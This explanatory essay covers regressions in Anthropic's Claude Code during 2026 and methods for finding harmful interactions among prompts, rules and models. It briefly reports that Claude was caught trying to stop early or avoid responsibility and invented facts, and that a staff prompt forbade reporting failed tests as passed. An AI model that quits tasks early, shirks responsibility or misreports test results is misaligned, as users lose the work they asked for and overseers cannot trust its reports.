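The three bugs were also hard to detect because they had different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look like random variation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, and an evaluation that bypassed the production routing could not have found the routing error.

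### Three changes to Claude Code

In 2026 the faults were in the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes that affected Claude Code, the Agent SDK and Cowork. They did not affect developers who called the models directly through the API.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
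| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Only the first two changes were live together, for 12 days, though InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes the changes as overlapping. During those 12 days, a user's model could have both reasoned less and lost its earlier reasoning. Anthropic does not report testing that combination.

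The first change lowered the default effort setting from high to medium. This setting influences how much reasoning text the model generates before it answers or acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company accepted that trade-off. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. The company later called medium "the wrong tradeoff". In this case, it had seen the loss in its tests but misjudged how much it would matter to users.

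### Reasoning that kept disappearing

The second change began as a sensible way to save time by removing old reasoning from conversations. Anthropic caches the processing it has already done on a conversation so that the next request does not have to repeat it. It deletes the cache after a period of inactivity, so a user who returns has to wait while the model processes the whole conversation again. Removing old reasoning leaves less to process, which shortens the wait.

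Claude Code should have deleted older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it then told the API on every later turn to keep only the latest block of reasoning. The conversation still included the model's edits but lost most of the reasons for them. For example, the model might decide not to rename a function because another program depended on it, then rename it a few turns later because that reasoning had been deleted. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The repeated deletions also prevented the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

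The bug got through human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which few tests would include. Two unrelated changes, an internal experiment with message queuing and a new way of displaying reasoning in Claude Code, then hid it from the engineers looking for it. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers could miss it even when they tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

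Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) notes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he does much of his prompting in them. How often testers encounter a condition can be a poor guide to how often users do.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With access to all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered a single bug that engineers had already located, so it is weak evidence of how many bugs either model would catch in routine use.

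### Twenty-five words

Anthropic made the third change because Opus 4.7 tended to produce long messages. The change added a line to the system prompt instructing the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. A tool call is an action such as reading a file or running a test. Anthropic released the line with the new model after several weeks of internal tests found no regression.

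During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line. Anthropic does not name the evaluation, give a margin of error or explain whether 3% means percentage points. If the engineers tested many lines on many evaluations, some drops of this size could be due to chance. The drop appeared in both models, which makes chance less likely and suggests that the upgrade to Opus 4.7 did not make the line harmful.

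Anthropic does not explain how the limit reduced coding quality either. The text between tool calls may serve as working notes that stay in the conversation and influence later steps. The company had observed that Opus 4.7's long output made it better at hard problems.

The earlier tests may have missed the drop because they covered too few kinds of task, or because a 3% change is hard to distinguish from noise without a large sample. A third possible reason comes from Claude Code's source code, which Anthropic accidentally published on March 31 (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). *Steering Behavior Through Prompts* found the same length limits in that code, switched on only for Anthropic's staff. According to a comment in the code, the limits reduced output by about 1.2% compared with a request to "be concise", and were for staff only "to measure quality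 impact first".

Staff also had instructions that the public did not. *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026) found that the staff prompt told the model to act as a collaborator, to check that its work ran before calling it complete, and never to report failed tests as passed. For larger jobs, a second agent tried to break the result. The public prompt told the model to try the simplest approach first and "be extra concise".

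Staff may therefore have used the length limits with instructions that offset them, while the public received the limits on top of other requests for brevity. This is an inference from code that predates the release by two weeks, and Anthropic may also have tested the limits in the public prompt. But the inference fits the company's statement that the line caused damage "in combination with other prompt changes".

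### What removing one line can reveal

The other lines in the prompt affect whether such tests find an interaction. Suppose a coding score is 80 when the prompt contains neither the length limit nor a second request for brevity.

| Lines in the prompt | If the lines do harm only together | If either line does the same harm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 80 |
| Length limit only | 80 | 77 |
| Second line only | 80 | 77 |
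| Both | 77 | 77 |

In the middle column, adding the limit to a prompt without the second line does not lower the score, but removing it from the complete prompt raises the score by 3 points. In the right-hand column, removing either line alone from the complete prompt changes nothing, so both lines look harmless even though together they lower the score by 3 points. Anthropic's case resembles the middle column, but the company has not published scores for the other combinations.

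InfoQ reports that one user still found instructions to be brief in the prompt after Anthropic announced that it had removed the limits. The user wrote a script to counteract them and reported better output, which InfoQ treats as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. This evidence is weak because one person made the comparison without a control. The instructions could also have been older, since the leaked public prompt already included such instructions in March.

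Users could not easily have identified the new line. The April 16 entries in Anthropic's *Changelog* list dozens of changes, including details as small as the names of plan files, but do not mention the length limits.

### An audit of session logs

Before Anthropic published its explanation, Stella Laurenzo filed a long complaint on GitHub. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies Laurenzo as that director. According to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Ben Vanik analysed the data. Vanik posted the results in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). They cover 6,852 Claude Code sessions from January 30 to April 1, with 234,760 tool calls.

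| | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |

The logs show a large change in how Claude Code worked on these projects, but much of it came before March 4, the date of the first change in Anthropic's postmortem. The cache bug, which cleared old reasoning, overlapped with only the last week of the data, and Anthropic added the length limits after the data ended. The audit could therefore have detected at most the lower effort setting and a few days of the cache bug, although InfoQ writes that the symptoms align closely with the three causes.

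Vanik's report instead linked the decline to Anthropic's decision to hide reasoning from users, which the company phased in during early March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that the change affected only the display. The report estimated the median block of reasoning at about 2,200 characters in early February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 once all of it was hidden. The drop therefore came before the reasoning was hidden, which supports Cherny on the timing.

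Cherny named another change that fits the timing better. On February 9, Claude Code began using adaptive thinking with Opus 4.6. Under adaptive thinking, the model's learned decision about how long to reason replaces a fixed budget set by hand. Cherny later examined five transcripts from a user whose sessions were already at high effort. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a list of software packages. Cherny suggested restoring the fixed budget as a temporary measure. One user reported a huge improvement, but another got similarly poor results. The postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, so it neither confirms nor rules out this cause.

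The audit has serious weaknesses too. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it from one user's logs, and most of that user's January logs were missing. The early period contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the later periods. Reads per edit fell from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first partial week and the next, before adaptive thinking arrived, which suggests that the ratio depended heavily on the type of work. In early March the user also went from running at most three sessions at once to running five to ten or more, across ten projects.

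It reports that a script that caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. That contrast may be partly an artefact, because the user wrote the script in response to those behaviours and it may not have been running earlier.

*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. The much older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%, so the 52% figure is not evidence of a sudden decline.

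Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. A week before the postmortem, the company denied that the lower effort setting was related to a shortage, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). It later told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Lower effort does use less computing power, but the published evidence isn't enough to determine why Anthropic chose it.

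### Two sets of promises

After the 2025 failures, Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish working from broken versions, continuous quality checks on its production systems, and better tools for investigating complaints. In the Hacker News discussion *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one user asked why the promised checks had not caught the faults of 2026. Anthropic did not answer this directly in its postmortem. One likely reason is that checks on the API would have found nothing wrong, since the new faults were in Claude Code. To catch the cache bug, Anthropic would have needed to test the public version of Claude Code by leaving a session idle for an hour and then continuing it for several turns.

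The 2026 promises deal more directly with the product. More staff will use the exact public build. Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, with further tests of individual lines. Changes meant for one model will apply only to that model, and changes that might reduce quality will reach users gradually, after a trial period. Evaluating each model separately would help with instructions such as the one in Kothari's experiment that worked for Haiku and Opus but not for Sonnet. It would help less with faults that appear only in unusual sessions, such as the cache bug.

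Three months later, Anthropic went further and deleted over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations. Engineers had found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the user's request and other instruction files contradicted one another. A shorter system prompt has fewer instructions that can interact badly. But the length limits had also shown no loss in the first evaluations, so the new tests could have missed a loss too if they weren't broad enough.

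## How such interactions can be found before and after release

Even the broad evaluations that Anthropic has promised for Claude Code cannot cover every combination of instructions. A product with 20 rules that can each be on or off has 190 pairs of rules and 1,048,576 possible combinations. At one minute per combination, a complete test would take about two years, and engineers would have to repeat it for each new model. They have to choose which combinations to test before release, then look for failures in the rest while people use the product.

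### Testing the version that users get

The simplest method is to test the whole system in the exact version that customers have. Small differences can matter. For example, She and colleagues found that adding documents changed guardrails' verdicts.

Such tests are slower and more expensive than component tests, and a bad result does not show which part to change. They also miss situations that testers don't think to create. The Claude Code cache bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. X uses different parameters for different groups of users, so its feed has no single public version to test.

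### Testing pairs and full combinations

Pairwise testing uses a small set of configurations in which every pair of rules appears in all four ways: both on, both off, and each on without the other. Eight configurations are enough for 20 rules. Every rule is off in the first configuration, and each rule is on in a different four of the other seven. Any two sets of four overlap, because 4 + 4 is more than 7, so every pair of rules is on together at least once. Each set also contains a configuration that the other lacks, so each rule is on without the other at least once. There are 35 ways to choose four from seven, so the same eight configurations could cover 35 rules.

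Researchers have recently begun to use combinatorial interaction testing on language models, according to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026). Pairwise tests may miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings are combined. As *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains, testers also have to reduce a continuous quantity to a few values, so tests with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 could miss a problem at 0.7.

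Eight configurations may be enough to find a crash. A drop in average quality is harder to find, because engineers have to measure how much each combination changes the score. A full factorial test does this by running every combination. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five blocks of hand-written prompt text, which covered planning, using a search tool, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (checking one's own progress). The main test used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on questions that require facts from several articles. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the answers match the correct ones.

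| Blocks in the prompt | One run of 100 questions | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 28.4 | 23.3 |
| Tool and reasoning | 21.7 | 21.5 |
| Tool and reflection | 21.2 | 19.3 |
| Tool, reasoning and reflection | 27.1 | 22.0 |
| All five | 21.0 | 17.7 |

The tool instructions alone scored higher than all five blocks together. In the single run, reasoning and reflection each lowered the score by about 7 points, but together they lowered it by only 1.3, which is 12.6 points less than the sum of their separate effects. Over ten runs, this interaction shrank to 4.5 points. The best score also fell from 28.4 to 23.3, as often happens when the winner is picked from 32 noisy scores.

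The effects also depended on the model. Adding reflection to the tool instructions lowered the small model's score by 7.2 points but raised the larger Llama 3.1 70B's score by 7.2, each in a single run. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.6 with the tool alone and 39.8 with all five blocks. More capable models may be less sensitive to unnecessary instructions, at least on this task.

Each extra component doubles the number of configurations in a full factorial test. *TESTNAV* (2026) points out that, for large models, every configuration means running the whole evaluation set again. Ablation needs fewer runs, since removing five components one at a time takes only six configurations, including the complete one. *Beyond the Model* (2026) used ablation on a coding agent with two recent models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Specialised helper agents improved both models' results, while general-purpose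 helpers and compressing the conversation could make them worse. But, as the Claude Code example showed, ablation can miss two lines that each do the same harm.

Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. If a team checks all 190 pairs at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect nine or ten apparent interactions even if none exist.

### How many factors does a failure involve?

Pairwise testing is useful only if most failures involve one or two factors, and evidence from conventional software suggests that they do. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) reviewed several sets of bug reports. Among 109 medical device recalls, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. For a web server, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that about 40%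 of failures came from a single value, another 30% from two, and almost 90% from three or fewer.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards institute, calls this pattern the interaction rule. In several studies, testing every combination of four to six factors found all the faults that exhaustive testing did, but NIST adds that this does not guarantee finding every defect. The bug reports cover only faults that someone noticed and traced. Faults that need a rare combination of factors are harder to find, so the reports may undercount them.

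Pairwise testing did less well on the software that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. It found over 80% of the bugs in some categories, but only about half of those in the planning engine and its interfaces. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may be less effective when failures depend on a sequence of events. Such failures would include the Claude Code cache bug and those involving fraud rules that share a blacklist.

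It is less clear that the rule applies to learned components. A setting in ordinary software usually has a short list of possible values, while any word in a message to a chatbot might affect the answer. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested the idea on five image and language classifiers. They altered the inputs in three ways, such as changing an image's brightness, zoom and blur, with six levels of each. They ran the 91 combinations with at most two alterations and used the results to predict the other 125. The predictions of aggregate accuracy were generally off by less than 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer model runs than testing every combination.

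This suggests that we can learn a lot about larger combinations from pairs, but the error reached 10.9 points when all three alterations were fairly severe. An error that large would hide a 3-point drop in quality. The study also included no hand-written rules, because Arif and colleagues altered only the inputs to a single model.

Liu tested blocks of hand-written prompt text, and a formula that adds up a separate effect for each block explains 92% of the variation among the 32 scores. Liu concludes that teams can assess each block independently. But the presence or absence of the tool instructions alone explains about 86% of the variation, partly because those instructions also told the model how to submit an answer. The formula's good fit is therefore weak evidence that the other four blocks do not interact.

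### How many test items are enough?

Suppose an upgrade lowers the share of tasks a product completes from 70% to 67%. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each version gets its own random sample of tasks, the number needed per version is:

(1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760

The first bracket reflects the chosen error rates, and the second reflects how much the results vary by chance. With only 500 tasks per version, the team would detect the drop about 17% of the time.

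Running both versions on the same tasks requires fewer tasks, because a task that is easy or hard for both no longer adds noise. Only tasks whose result changes between versions provide information about the difference. If *d* is the share of tasks whose result changes, the second bracket becomes *d* − 0.03².

| Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 430 |
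| 6.5% | 3.5% | 860 |
| 11.5% | 8.5% | 1,740 |
| 23.1% | 20.1% | 3,760 |

In the last row, the two versions' results are unrelated, so testing both on the same tasks doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed. In the second row, 500 tasks would give the team a 57% chance of detecting the drop. Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, which makes more results change and raises the number of tasks needed. Averaging several runs of each task reduces this noise.

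*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) kept each user request the same and changed only the system prompt, so differences in the requests could not explain differences in the answers. With 72 system prompts and 3,370 test items, a full test required about 243,000 answers from each model. The researchers used smaller subsets for the three frontier models.

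Measuring an interaction takes more data than comparing two versions, because an interaction is a difference between two differences. If each of the four configurations runs on a separate sample of tasks, detecting a 3-point interaction would take about 7,500 tasks per configuration, or roughly 30,000 runs in total. That is four times as many as detecting a 3-point difference between two versions would take.

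### Live traffic and logs

Test sets may not resemble what customers do. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) argue that financial institutions should not approve language model applications on benchmark scores alone, because a high score does not show whether the complete system retrieves the right documents, stays within its guardrails or passes difficult cases to a person. They want institutions to treat a new model, prompt template or guardrail as a controlled change, and to retest accepted cases, known failures and high-risk situations each time. They base their approach on validating such systems at the company Prometeia, but do not report how many failures it prevents.

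One recommended method is replay, which runs recorded inputs through a changed system. Engineers can repeat the same task with document search turned off or with a different model to help locate the cause of a failure. Replay takes few resources and puts no customers at risk. Aparício and colleagues used it to find fraud rules that a merchant could remove. But replay cannot show what would have happened after a different decision. A shop has to let through a random sample of the payments it would otherwise decline to learn whether they are honest, and a recorded conversation stops being realistic once the new chatbot gives a different answer.

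In shadow mode, a new version processes live requests alongside the old one, but users receive only the old version's output. This roughly doubles the computing required. Shadow mode would quickly expose a threshold that had stopped working, since the two versions would block very different numbers of messages. It can't show how people would respond to the new version. An agent in shadow mode also needs simulated tools so that it doesn't send the same email twice.

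A staged or "canary" release gives the new version to a small share of users first. This limits the damage and shows how real users react, but it may miss rare failures. If a fault affects one session in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 sessions, and someone still has to notice the fault. Small trials also miss problems that appear only at scale, such as the backlog of Waymo's requests during the blackout.

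Logs make all these methods more informative. For each request, the system can record the versions of the model and prompt, the model's original output, every rule that fired and what the user finally received. If blocks by one rule fall by half on the day of a model upgrade, engineers know to check how that rule interacts with the new model. Payzun and colleagues recommend recording when fallbacks activate. Logging takes up storage and creates privacy risks. A log of rules that fired won't show when a rule should have fired but didn't, unless engineers also record near misses, such as scores just below a threshold.

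### Looking for unsafe combinations on paper

Engineers can find some conflicts before they run any code. Kästner and colleagues write that teams commonly inspect components in pairs, comparing their goals, the resources they use and their assumptions about the world. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, so inspecting them all at ten minutes a pair would take about 32 hours.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more structured method, developed at MIT for complex systems. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of which people and components control what, and ask how each control action could be unsafe. Applied in hindsight to hard braking in the Tempe car, the questions might produce this:

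| How an action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It does not happen when needed | The car does not brake hard because it can no longer avoid the collision entirely |
| It happens when it should not | The car brakes for a false alarm and the vehicle behind hits it |
| It happens too early or too late | Braking waits one second after the software registers an emergency |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The car releases the brakes while a person is still in its path |

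Finally, the analysts look for the circumstances that could produce each unsafe action. In the third row, the operator is the one who can brake during that second, so the delay is dangerous if the operator is looking at a phone. STPA can therefore reveal a hazard even if every component works as its designers intended. However, it takes a lot of expert time, does not estimate how likely each hazard is, and depends on the analysts' imagination. The table is also much easier to fill in after the crash than it would have been before.

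One data scientist interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to derive requirements for language model products and links every test to a requirement, so a failed test shows which requirement the product did not meet. This is one person's account, and the study did not measure whether the method found more faults.

### What practitioners do

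That data scientist was unusually systematic among the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed in early 2025. Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying the product to see whether its answers felt right. Thirteen used some kind of automated test. Seventeen had trouble turning results into improvements, often because they could not tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model was at fault. One said the cause turned out to be "the combination of these six things", and isolating it required a separate set of tests.

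The researchers found their interviewees through their own networks, social media and conferences, so the proportions may not hold across the industry. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a larger study at Microsoft, with 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. In that study, manual testing took up 76.6% of teams' testing effort, and only 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms. Less experienced developers have similar trouble. In *Testing the Untestable?*, Magalhaes, Santos and Stuart-Verner (2025) analysed 99 reports by students who had built language model applications. The problems included failures when students connected the parts of their applications.

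These studies suggest that many teams already test whole products, at least by hand. But the teams often lack a way to trace a bad result to a particular combination of parts.

### Incident databases and mandatory reports

Public records of failures could help teams learn from one another, but they rarely contain enough detail. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm, has an entry on the names that ChatGPT could not write. The entry is based on three newspaper and website articles, and qualifies its description of the cause with "reportedly". It was automatically labelled with "AI" as the main cause and "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk. Someone searching by those labels could not distinguish failures caused by a hand-written filter from those caused by a faulty model. The database also groups repeated incidents with the same cause under the first report,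 so counting its entries does not give the number of failures.

Mandatory reports come from the companies, which know more but have reasons to withhold information. Cruise blacked out parts of its crash reports, and Waymo initially withheld the number of stalled cars. Reports to a regulator can also be too vague to explain a fault. Kuhn and colleagues note that only 109 of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices contained enough information to determine how many conditions had triggered the failure.

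None of these sources can give a failure rate, because that requires knowing how often people used the products and what share of failures someone noticed and reported. Suppose a robotaxi that blocks streets and a fraud rule that declines honest customers each have 1,000 harmful interactions a year. If witnesses report 400 of the robotaxi cases but only one fraud case reaches a database, the records would make the robotaxi look 400 times worse. These sources can show that a kind of failure is possible and sometimes how it happened, but not how common it is.

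### Fewer rules, or a single learned model

A company can also reduce the number of interactions it has to find. Cutting 20 rules to 10 reduces the pairs from 190 to 45 and the combinations from 1,048,576 to 1,024. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich advises teams replacing an old system to turn its heuristics (rules of thumb) into features or handle them outside the model.

A spam filter can use a blocklist as an input to its model or as a separate rule. If the model receives "this sender is on the blocklist" as a feature, training sets the list's weight and retraining can adjust it, but the product is not guaranteed to block every listed sender. A separate rule guarantees that, but it also keeps the blocked messages out of the model's training data.

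End-to-end learning trains one model to do the whole task, such as choosing a steering angle directly from sensor data. Kästner and colleagues argue that people divide software into parts because they can't think about all of it at once, and that learning algorithms don't share this limit. A single network has no hand-written rules between its stages to go out of date after an upgrade, but the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described remains inside the network.

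The company also has fewer places to inspect the system and intervene. Engineers can change a hand-written braking limit or add a name to a filter without retraining anything, but a network has no single line of code for such a rule. The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash because the car's software produced separate labels and predicted paths, whereas an end-to-end car might record only its sensor data and its steering and braking commands. Developers can train the network to report the objects it detects, but those reports may not reflect what determined the steering.
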